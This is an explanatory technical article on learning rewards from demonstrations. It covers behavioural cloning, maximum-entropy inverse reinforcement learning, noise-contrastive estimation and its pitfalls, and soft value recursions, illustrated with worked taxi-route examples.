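# Learning a reward from demonstrations by classification: noise-contrastive estimation, energy-based inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

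## Demonstrations, rewards and energies

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a skill from records of an expert at work, such as recordings of a person steering a robot arm or the journeys of taxi drivers. The program may copy what the expert did, or it may infer a numerical score that the expert seems to be pursuing and then pursue that score in its own way. Inferring the score is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Since the mid-2010s, a family of methods has used a classifier for both purposes. The classifier estimates the probability that a stretch of behaviour came from the expert and not from the program in training. In some of these methods, one can recover the expert's score from the trained classifier.

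### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a taxi driver takes passengers from a railway station to an airport. The *state* s is the situation at any moment, chiefly the junction where the taxi is. The *action* a is the driver's choice of the next road. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, here one journey. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a step was; time, tolls and fuel would all lower the reward for a stretch of road. *Cost* is the reward with its sign reversed, and c(τ) is the total cost of a trajectory.

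Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formulates reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the reward is known. In imitation learning, the learner has *demonstrations* instead of a reward. These are trajectories that an expert produced. Suppose the expert is a driver who takes route A to the airport on 60% of journeys, route B on 30% and route C on 10%. These frequencies are the distribution of the demonstrations, p(τ). The learner's policy produces trajectories with its own distribution, q(τ).

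### Copying, matching and inferring

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as supervised learning. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs. It uses no reward, and the learner never has to act during training. The method is still in use. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how cloning on large sets of human demonstrations has produced generalist robot policies.

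A cloned policy can fail when it runs by itself because its own actions determine which states it meets next, whereas supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed this out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A cloned driver who misses one turning lands in a street that no demonstration covers, has little basis for choosing what to do there, and strays further. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε errors on average over a journey of T steps. Each step has a chance ε of taking the policy off the expert's route, after which it can err at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is as many as ten errors per journey on average, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only one step.

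With discrete actions, such as the choice of a road or a word, this *compounding error* grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and the right loss function can sometimes remove that growth. Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, are harder. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system itself damps out disturbances.

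Some remedies stay within cloning. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without a new observation. Another remedy is to add noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking prevents the exponential growth of errors where the system is stable without feedback, and that noise prevents it where only the expert's control keeps the system stable. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning's performance depends strongly on the length of the task, but pointed to a policy class that cannot represent the expert, rather than scarce data, as the cause.

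According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for machines that act in the physical world, a policy with low imitation error can still fail when it runs, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it will encounter. The survey also mentions tasks that learners solved from recorded human demonstrations but that competing reinforcement-learning methods could not solve. Compounding error is therefore a reason to consider alternatives to behavioral cloning, but a fairly weak one where demonstrations are plentiful and varied.

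A learner can also compare its whole runs with the expert's. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's miles of motorway and number of left turns. They looked for a policy whose average feature totals equal the expert's, because such a policy earns the same reward whatever the true weights are. A policy that strays into side streets has different totals, so training can correct it.

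This correction requires running the learner's own policy, in the real environment or a simulator. Without such runs, inverse reinforcement learning loses most of its advantage over cloning, because the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to it when it learns from recordings alone.

The remaining option is to infer the reward and then optimise it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach skills to machines and to find out what reward a natural system optimises. In the taxi example, a reward is more useful than a copied policy if roadworks close route A. A record of which way the driver usually turned is then of little help, but a table of how bad the driver considers each kind of road still ranks the remaining routes. Ng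 and Russell also encountered the main difficulty of the field, which is that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

### Energy-based models

The version of IRL on which the classifier methods build takes its mathematical form from energy-based models. Such a model describes a probability distribution through one number for each possible item x, the energy E(x):

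p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Low energy means high probability. Z is the *normalising constant*, also called the partition function. It is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible x, or the integral if x is continuous. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add to one.

This form is appealing because E can be chosen freely, as Dai and Du explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026). Other probability models often need a special structure, such as a chain of conditional probabilities, to guarantee that the total probability is one. An energy needs no such structure as long as Z is finite, so E can be a neural network with a single output. The drawback is that Z is usually impossible to compute.

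Comparing the probabilities of two items does not require Z, because their ratio p(x)/p(y) equals exp(E(y) − E(x)). Adding the same constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies Z and every exp(−E) by the same factor. For example, if routes A, B and C have energies of 0, log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 6 ≈ 1.79, the terms exp(−E) are 1, 1/2 and 1/6. Their sum Z is 5/3, and dividing each term by Z gives back the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 5 to each energy would change Z but give the same probabilities.

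### The maximum-entropy model of an expert

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a model of behaviour. They began from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's feature totals match the expert's, and observed that many distributions over trajectories satisfy it. Among these they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to particular trajectories beyond what the matching requires. The solution is an energy-based model whose energy is total cost. In the notation of Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, it reads

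p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z(θ)

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the cost. In the 2008 model these are the weights on the features; in later work they are often the weights of a neural network.

The trajectory with the lowest cost is the most likely, trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. The expert may therefore make mistakes, but their probability is assumed to fall exponentially with their cost. This assumption is convenient but may not be true of people. The formula is exact when each action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities, an approximation that holds when the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

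Because Z runs over whole trajectories, the maximum-entropy model gives equally good trajectories equal probability. Suppose three equally good roads lead to the airport and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each road a probability of 1/3. A model that distributes probability separately at each junction can instead give 50% to the road that shares no stretch and 25% to each of the other two, because of where the roads fork.

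Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They represented the road network with over 300,000 states, learned costs for 22 features of roads and turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, against 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that assumed the fastest route. These gains were modest, but the improvement in probabilities was larger. The average log-probability of a driven route rose from −7.91 under the junction-by-junction model to −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model, so the maximum-entropy model typically gave the driven route nearly three times as much probability.

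### Fitting the cost

To fit θ one makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. Write 𝔼_demo for an average over demonstrations and 𝔼_model for an average over trajectories drawn from p_θ. Taking the negative logarithm of the model turns the division by Z into an addition, so the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = 𝔼_demo[c_θ(τ)] + log Z(θ)

The gradient ∇, the vector of derivatives with respect to θ, shows which way to move. The first term gives 𝔼_demo[∇c_θ(τ)]. For the second, differentiate the integral that defines Z:

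∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) · (−∇c_θ(τ)) dτ = −𝔼_model[∇c_θ(τ)]

The last step works because exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z(θ) is just p_θ(τ). Together the two terms give

∇L(θ) = 𝔼_demo[∇c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_model[∇c_θ(τ)]

Training moves θ against this gradient. This lowers the cost of trajectories in the demonstrations and raises the cost of trajectories to which the current model assigns high probability. The two effects cancel for a trajectory when its probability under the model matches its frequency in the demonstrations.

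In the three-route example, suppose each route has its own learnable cost, starting at zero. The model gives every route a probability of 1/3. The gradient for route A is 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27, for B it is 0.3 − 0.33 = −0.03, and for C it is 0.1 − 0.33 = −0.23. One step of size 1 against the gradient lowers the cost of A by 0.27 and raises the costs of B and C by 0.03 and 0.23. The model's probabilities become about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Further steps bring them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the gradient is zero.

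When the cost is a weighted sum of features, a zero gradient means that the model's feature totals equal the expert's. Inferring the reward therefore also matches the expert's behaviour on those features. The learner then performs as well as the expert whatever the expert's true weights are, so good performance is weak evidence that the learned weights are correct.

The first term of the gradient is easy to compute because it is an average over recordings. The second is an average over the model's own trajectories. Computing it exactly requires the probability of every possible trajectory, and therefore Z, and both change whenever θ changes. A task with only four actions and fifty steps already has 4⁵⁰ action sequences, about 10³⁰. The second term is still necessary, because without it training could reduce the loss without limit by lowering the cost of every trajectory.

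Ziebart and colleagues could avoid listing the trajectories because they had a complete map of the roads. Few problems come with such a map, so other methods estimate Z from samples. *rePIRL* (2026) applies the same exponential model to the reasoning steps of language models, and still has to approximate Z with trajectories from a policy trained alongside the reward.

### Generative adversarial networks

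The classifier comes from the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a method for generating data such as images by training two models against each other. The *generator* turns random noise into samples with density q(x). The *discriminator* D receives a sample and outputs the probability D(x) that it came from the real data, which has density p(x). The discriminator trains on an equal mixture of real and generated samples, and its loss is the average of −log D(x) on the real ones plus the average of −log(1 − D(x)) on the generated ones. The generator trains to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator minimizes the loss separately at each x. That loss is −p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x)), and setting its derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). In imitation learning, the demonstrations replace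 the real data and the learner's policy replaces the generator. If a novice takes the three routes equally often, the best discriminator gives route A a probability of 0.64 of being the expert's, route B 0.47 and route C 0.23. Once the policy reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly, the probability is one half for every route.

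## Learning an energy by telling data from noise

A GAN's discriminator compares real data with samples whose density is usually unknown. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (NCE) uses the same kind of classifier, but compares the data with noise drawn from a density that the user has chosen and can calculate. Because the noise density is known exactly, the trained classifier determines the data density, including its normalising constant. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, developed the theory and used the method to fit a model with more than 50,000 parameters to patches of wildlife photographs. NCE works for any kind of data, so x below may be an image, a sentence or a taxi journey.

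### From a classifier to an energy

The user picks a noise density n(x), for example a Gaussian (a bell curve), and draws ν noise samples for every data point. Data points receive the label 1 and noise samples the label 0. The best possible classifier has the same form as the best GAN discriminator, with ν n(x) in place of q(x):

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + ν n(x))

The *logit*, log D − log(1 − D), turns this fraction into a sum, log p(x) − log n(x) − log ν. If the model for p(x) is exp(−E(x))/Z, then

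logit(x) = −E(x) − log Z − log n(x) − log ν

A program can calculate the last two terms exactly, so only the energy, typically a neural network, and the single number log Z have to be learned. Training is ordinary logistic regression, which adjusts the energy and log Z to minimise the average of −log D(x) over the data plus ν times the average of −log(1 − D(x)) over the noise.

Dai and Du give the gradient of this loss with respect to the energy's parameters:

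𝔼_data[(1 − D(x)) ∇E(x)] − ν 𝔼_noise[D(x) ∇E(x)]

Like the maximum-likelihood gradient, the noise-contrastive gradient lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of other samples. These other samples come from the noise distribution, so training never has to sample from the model. The weights 1 − D and D measure how wrong the classifier is about each sample, so samples it already classifies correctly with confidence contribute little to the gradient.

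### The three routes against uniform noise

Suppose the noise picks each of the three routes to the airport with probability 1/3, and there is one noise journey per recorded journey (ν = 1). The noise then behaves like the novice in the previous section, so D is the same, and the logits and energies follow from it:

| Route | Data p | Noise n | D | Logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.643 | 0.588 | 0 |
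| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.474 | −0.105 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.231 | −1.204 | 1.792 |

Since log ν is 0 and log n is −1.099 for every route, each logit equals −E − log Z + 1.099. With the energy of A fixed at zero, its logit of 0.588 gives log Z = 0.511, so Z is 5/3. Substituting this log Z into the logits of B and C gives energies of 0.693 and 1.792. These are the energies that reproduced the driver's frequencies in the previous section, and computing them did not require a sum over routes.

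One energy had to be fixed because adding a constant to every energy and subtracting it from log Z leaves every logit unchanged. Most energy networks can add a constant to their own output, and for these log Z has no meaning by itself. Only the sum E(x) + log Z is meaningful, and it equals −log p(x).

### Why the normalising constant can be a free parameter

With maximum likelihood, we cannot learn log Z as a free parameter b. The average log-likelihood of the data would be minus their average energy, minus b. Lowering b by one would always raise the average log-likelihood by one, so it would grow without limit, and the "probabilities" would soon add up to far more than one. We therefore have to calculate Z from the energy at every step.

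In NCE, the noise samples keep b from falling without limit. Lowering b raises every logit, so the classifier assigns both data and noise samples a higher probability of being data. In the three-route example, lowering b from 0.511 to −0.489 reduces the data part of the loss from 0.64 to 0.29 but raises the noise part from 0.64 to 1.20, so the total increases from 1.28 to 1.50. The best b balances the two kinds of error, so that the average of 1 − D over the data equals ν times the average of D over the noise. In the example, both quantities are 0.449.

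Training produces one value of Z, for the final energy. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) calls this a pointwise estimate, as opposed to a formula for Z at every setting of the parameters. If the energy later changes, the learned value no longer applies.

### Guarantees and their price

Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, with unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to represent any function, the objective has exactly one optimum, at the true density of the data. The learned probabilities therefore add to one at the optimum, even though the training doesn't force them to.

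For a model with a finite number of parameters, they proved that the estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true density and that different settings can be told apart from the data. The noise density n(x) must also be positive wherever the data density p(x) is. If the noise never included route C, every journey on C would be real, and the classifier could keep improving indefinitely by lowering the energy of C. We would know from the recordings that the driver sometimes takes C, but we couldn't estimate how often by comparing them with the noise.

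NCE avoids computing Z but loses some accuracy for a given amount of data. When data are plentiful, maximum likelihood attains the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. For models whose normalizing constant is known, NCE approaches the same variance as ν grows, whatever the noise distribution. If the noise has the same density as the data, the variance is (1 + 1/ν) times the optimum, which is twice the optimum at ν = 1 and 1.1 times at ν = 10. The guarantee does not strictly extend to models that also learn log Z, but in simulations with four-dimensional data, learning it barely affected the accuracy of the other parameters.

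Those simulations also show diminishing returns from adding noise samples. Going from one noise sample per data point to ten cut the squared error by 53% on average, and going from ten to a hundred cut it by a further 18%. In tests with 10 to 80 dimensions, NCE with a fixed ν did increasingly worse than maximum likelihood as the dimension rose. Setting ν between half the number of dimensions and the full number kept the error at about two to four times that of maximum likelihood.

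An older alternative, *importance sampling*, estimates Z directly by averaging exp(−E(x))/n(x) over noise samples. Gutmann and Hyvärinen compared it with NCE, using the same Gaussian noise for both. NCE was more accurate for the same computing time on data with more extreme values than a Gaussian produces, and the two performed equally well on smoother data. This is probably because one rare sample with a huge ratio can dominate the importance-sampling average, whereas D never exceeds one.

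### Picking the real sample out of a line-up

A variant called *ranking NCE* removes log Z from the problem altogether. It hides one real sample among K noise samples, and the model has to identify it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that sample i is the real one is

[exp(−E(x_i)) / n(x_i)] / Σ_k [exp(−E(x_k)) / n(x_k)]

where the sum runs over all K + 1 samples. Each term should also contain a factor 1/Z, but the factor is the same above and below the line and cancels. In the three-route example, if the line-up consists of one journey on route A and one on route C, the model should give A a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. That figure depends only on the difference between their energies.

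Ranking is most useful when the normalising constant Z varies with the input. A next-word model has a different Z for every preceding text, and a next-action model has a different Z for every state. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, showed that binary NCE with a single constant can then converge to a wrong answer. Their example has two inputs and two outputs. The model gives a weight of θ₁ to the first output after the first input, and θ₂ to each of the other three combinations. The true weights are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, so Z is 4 after the first input and 6 after the second. The true probability of the first output after the first input is therefore 1/4, but binary NCE converges to 3/10, however much data and noise it has. Ranking NCE converges to the right probabilities with any number of noise samples, even one.

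Ranking does not determine the absolute level of the energy or recover the normalising constant Z, so computing the probability of a new sample requires a separate estimate of Z. In a model with inputs, the energies can also shift by a different constant for each input without changing the ranking. If the inputs are states and the outputs are actions, the comparison shows which action the expert prefers in each state, but not whether one state is better than another.

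Ranking is the safer choice in theory, but the binary form can do better in practice when a large network comes close enough to satisfying its stricter assumption. Ma and Collins trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model's prediction is spread across (lower is better). With 1,600 noise words per real word, their largest network reached 75.9 with binary NCE, 77.5 with ranking and 78.4 with maximum likelihood. They inferred that the network was flexible enough to keep Z nearly constant across texts by itself. Adding a penalty that pushes Z towards one for every text improved ranking to 75.0.

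### Noise that is too easy to spot

All these guarantees assume plentiful samples, and poor noise can make the number needed impractically large. Suppose the noise journeys come from a driver who turns at random at every junction. Almost none of them reach the airport, and each of the three sensible routes has a noise probability of one in a million. The ideal logits are then 13.3 for A and 11.5 for C. These still differ by 1.79, the correct energy difference, but D exceeds 0.99999 for both routes. A classifier that only checks whether the taxi reached the airport therefore does almost as well as the ideal one. A thousand noise journeys will probably include none of the three routes, leaving the sample with practically no evidence about how A compares with C.

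Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, called this the *density chasm*. They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(x) − log n(x) over the data, and found that classification becomes unreliable above about 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At 20 nats, a typical data point is about 500 million times as probable under the data density as under the noise. Trajectories easily reach this level because the divergence adds up over steps, so a gap of 0.2 nats per action becomes 20 nats after 100 actions.

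In one experiment, the data came from a Gaussian a million times narrower than the noise. The model had the right form and only one unknown parameter, which a grid search could find, so neither a bad model nor a bad optimiser could explain a large error. The estimate from 10,000 samples was still far off, and increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

Noise-contrastive estimation can be hard to optimize even with unlimited data. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, using data and noise that are both Gaussian with variance one and have means a distance R apart. If the model starts equal to the noise, the loss begins at log 2 ≈ 0.69. Its minimum is about exp(−R²/8), or roughly 0.000004 for R = 10. Near the minimum the loss is almost flat, so its gradient carries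 little information about where the true mean lies. They proved that gradient descent with the usual step sizes needs a number of steps exponential in R² to get close. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature, does no better with its usual step sizes.

They divide each gradient by its length, so that steps do not shrink where the loss is flat. They combined this with an exponential loss instead of the logarithmic one, and proved that the number of steps then grows only polynomially with the distance for a broad class of models, the exponential families. Dividing by the gradient's length also sped up training on images of handwritten digits. However, the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when data and noise lie far apart.

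A better optimiser cannot help when the samples carry too little information. The noise is often a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data. In *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) constructed simple data for which the number of samples needed with this noise grows exponentially with the dimension. The coordinates are independent, each with a single-peaked density proportional to exp(−x⁴/σ⁴). In one dimension, the data and noise have an overlap of 0.9905, where 1 means identical. Overlaps multiply across dimensions, so the overlap falls to 0.47 in 80 dimensions and about 0.00007 in 1,000. This may explain why Gutmann and Hyvärinen, who tested different data in at most 80 dimensions, found that a linear increase in noise was enough.

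### Bridging the gap

Rhodes and colleagues proposed to replace one easy classification with a series of hard ones. They create intermediate data sets by mixing each real sample with a noise sample in gradually changing proportions, and train a classifier for each neighbouring pair of sets. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the intermediate densities, then

log(p/n) = log(p/p₁) + log(p₁/p₂) + … + log(p_m/n)

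and the sum of the logits estimates the whole log-ratio. On the narrow Gaussian, this *telescoping* method was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000.

On handwritten digits, the benefit of telescoping over single-step NCE depended on the noise. Rhodes and colleagues scored models in bits per pixel, where lower is better. Gaussian noise alone scored 2.01. Single-step NCE hardly improved on it, scoring 1.99 to 2.01 by two independent estimates, while telescoping reached 1.35. When the noise was already a strong neural model of the digits, which scored 1.12, NCE reached 1.10 and telescoping 1.09.

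With an intermediate kind of noise, the learned constant was unreliable. The noise itself scored 1.40, and NCE appeared to improve this to 1.33 when the score was computed with its own learned Z. The independent estimates put the NCE model at 1.45 to 1.48, which is worse than the noise. A learned log Z therefore needs an independent check when data and noise are far apart.

Theory supports using intermediate steps, at least for the simpler task of finding Z when the energy is known. In *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants*, Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski (2023) proved that the error of a single-step NCE estimate grows exponentially with the squared distance between the parameters of the noise and of the target. With a path of intermediate densities, each a weighted geometric mean of the two, the error grows polynomially instead. They also proved that the NCE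 loss gives the smallest error in the family of classification losses they studied, which includes importance sampling. The proofs assume perfect samples from every intermediate density, which can take a lot of computation to produce.

Others change the classification task. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses one classifier with several classes instead of a chain of separate classifiers. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) blurs both the real and the contrasting samples at several strengths and averages the ranking loss over those strengths, which share most parameters. Stronger blur makes the real and contrasting samples overlap more, so they are harder to tell apart.

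*Conditional NCE* makes each noise sample by perturbing a real one, for example by adding a detour around one block to a taxi journey. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) describes it as a response to the difficulty of choosing noise. If a change from x to y is as likely as the reverse change, the log-odds that x is the original are E(y) − E(x), because Z and the noise density cancel. However, small perturbations compare only neighbours, so they provide little evidence about the relative energy of two very different routes.

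### The best noise

Noise far from the data works badly. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommended noise that is easy to sample, has a known density and resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance. In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) tested whether noise with the same distribution as the data works best. They fixed the total number of real and artificial samples and searched for the noise that gave the smallest error. The best noise differed from the data even in very simple problems. For estimating the variance of a Gaussian with equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best Gaussian noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data.

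If the noise need not be Gaussian, their formula for this problem makes the best noise density proportional to p(x)·|x² − θ|, where p is the data density and θ is the true variance. The formula is exact in the limit where almost all samples are noise. The factor |x² − θ| measures how strongly the log-density at x responds to a small change in θ. Good noise is therefore concentrated where data are common and plausible models predict different densities. The best proportion of noise samples was also generally not one half, although one half is optimal when noise and data have the same density.

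This result is hard to use directly because the formula contains the density being learned. Noise with the same distribution as the data is still a reasonable choice, since it gives a variance only (1 + 1/ν) times the optimum. *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (2026) treats it as the ideal choice for efficient estimation without the normalising constant, because the equations that define the estimate then become proportional to those of maximum likelihood. The disagreement probably arises because Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen count noise samples and data towards the same total.

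Across these results, a large gap between the noise and the data does far more harm than a small departure from the best noise. A fixed noise density rarely comes close to complex data, so it makes sense to improve the noise during training, as a GAN improves its generator. The 2022 study cites experiments in which such updates made NCE faster. In imitation learning, the learner's own policy can supply the noise if the probability of each trajectory under that policy can be computed.

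## The normalising constant over trajectories

When the data are whole trajectories, Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over every trajectory possible in the environment. A taxi cannot jump between distant junctions, so the sum excludes sequences with such jumps. Z therefore depends on the environment as well as the cost. If roadworks close route A, the costs of B and C do not change, so their terms are still 1/2 and 1/6, but Z falls from 5/3 to 2/3. The model then predicts route B on 75% of journeys and route C on 25%.

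### Exact computation

With a complete map, one can compute Z by working backwards from the end of the journey. Suppose first that every action has a certain outcome, so that action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. The *soft value* V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(−remaining cost) over all ways of finishing from s. It is zero at the destination, and elsewhere it follows from the values one step ahead:

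Q(s,a) = −c(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))

This is the *soft Bellman recursion*. It takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over actions, where the ordinary Bellman recursion takes a maximum to find the highest-reward route. The matching policy chooses actions with probability π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The exponent is the *soft advantage*, the action's value minus the state's soft value.

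Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels every intermediate soft value and leaves exp(−c(τ)) / exp(V(s₀)), where s₀ is the start state. This is the maximum-entropy model, so log Z = V(s₀), as shown in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

Suppose routes B and C share their first road and then fork, and each route's whole cost is on its last road. At the fork, V = log(1/2 + 1/6) = −0.405. At the station, Q is 0 for route A and −0.405 for the shared road, so V = log(1 + 2/3) = 0.511, which is the log Z of the previous sections. The policy takes A with probability 0.6 and the shared road with probability 0.4, then chooses B over C with probability 0.75. This gives the driver's frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

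The recursion takes little computation on a small map. With 1,000 junctions, four actions and fifty steps, it evaluates Q 200,000 times, although there are about 10³⁰ action sequences. For tasks without a fixed end, one discounts later rewards by a factor γ < 1 and repeats the recursion until the values stop changing.

However, the recursion requires a model of where every action leads, including actions the expert never takes. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that demonstrations are a poor source for this model, because they mostly show desired behaviour in desired states. Errors in the assumed dynamics can distort the estimated reward, since the expert's behaviour depends on both. They therefore estimate the reward and the dynamics together, and allow the expert's beliefs about the dynamics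 to be wrong.

### When outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, the 2008 maximum-entropy model weights each trajectory by exp(−c(τ)) times its transition probabilities. Suppose a driver can take a main road that always costs 1, or a shortcut over a level crossing that costs 0 if the barrier is up and 10 if it is down, each of which happens half the time. The main road has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.37, the shortcut with the barrier up has 0.5, and the shortcut with the barrier down has about 0.00002. Dividing by their sum, the model predicts the main road on 42% of journeys, the shortcut with the barrier up on 58%, and the shortcut with the barrier down on almost none, even though the barrier is down half the time.

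No driver can produce these frequencies, because half of all shortcuts meet a lowered barrier. The model treats the lucky outcome as something the driver can choose for a small penalty. Gleave and Toyer call this penalty a "log cost". Here it is log 2 ≈ 0.69, however bad the unlucky outcome is.

The error also affects the learned cost. Suppose a driver who cannot foresee the barrier takes the shortcut on 1.8% of journeys and finds the barrier raised on half of those. Fitting the 2008 model to these journeys, with the main road's cost held at 1, gives a cost of 5 whether the barrier is raised or lowered. The two outcomes occur equally often after the same choice, so the model can fit them only with equal costs.

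Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the quantity to maximise. *Causal entropy* counts only the uncertainty in the actions, given what the agent knows when it acts:

H = 𝔼[−Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)]

The ordinary entropy of a trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra part "bonus entropy", and maximising it draws the learned policy towards places where outcomes are unpredictable. Maximising causal entropy instead, with the same matching of features, gives a recursion that averages over the next state:

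Q(s,a) = −c(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The 2008 model uses log Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)) instead of the average. At the level crossing, this gives the shortcut a value of −0.69, while the average gives −5. The causal model uses the average, so it predicts the shortcut on 1.8% of journeys, which is where the figure above comes from. It fits those journeys with the true costs of 0 and 10, but any other pair of costs that averages 5 would fit equally well.

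When outcomes are random, each state has its own normalising constant, exp(V(s)). The soft value of the start state still serves as log Z in the likelihood of the demonstrations if the transition frequencies in the demonstrations match the true probabilities, which is a reasonable approximation for large data sets.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, also proved that the causal model minimises the worst-case log-loss of predicted actions when states are revealed one at a time. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. Controllers optimised for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. An earlier method that looks for a cost under which the demonstrations are optimal did badly, because no such cost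 existed.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal and ordinary models are identical when the outcome of every action is certain. The causal model is still used for random environments, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026). Most of the sampling methods below start from the ordinary model because its formula for a trajectory is simpler, so their estimates can go wrong in the same way when outcomes depend on chance.

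### Sampling from a fixed distribution

A robot arm has continuous positions and velocities, and its designer rarely has an exact model of what happens when it touches something. Importance sampling can still estimate Z, with M trajectories τ_j from a known distribution q as the noise samples and w_j as the weight of each:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j w_j, where w_j = exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

If q picks each of the three taxi routes with probability 1/3, the weights are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and their average over many journeys is 5/3. The same weights estimate the second term of the maximum-likelihood gradient, 𝔼_model[∇c(τ)], as Σ_j w_j ∇c(τ_j) / Σ_j w_j.

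Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this estimate to do without a model of the dynamics. They looked for the trajectory distribution closest to that of a baseline policy, among those whose feature totals approximately match the expert's. The solution is the baseline's density times exp(−c(τ))/Z. When they sample with a policy π, the weight of a trajectory becomes

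w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) · Π_t b(a_t|s_t) / π(a_t|s_t)

where b is the baseline policy. The transition probabilities appear in both densities and cancel, so the program has to run the environment but never has to know its probabilities.

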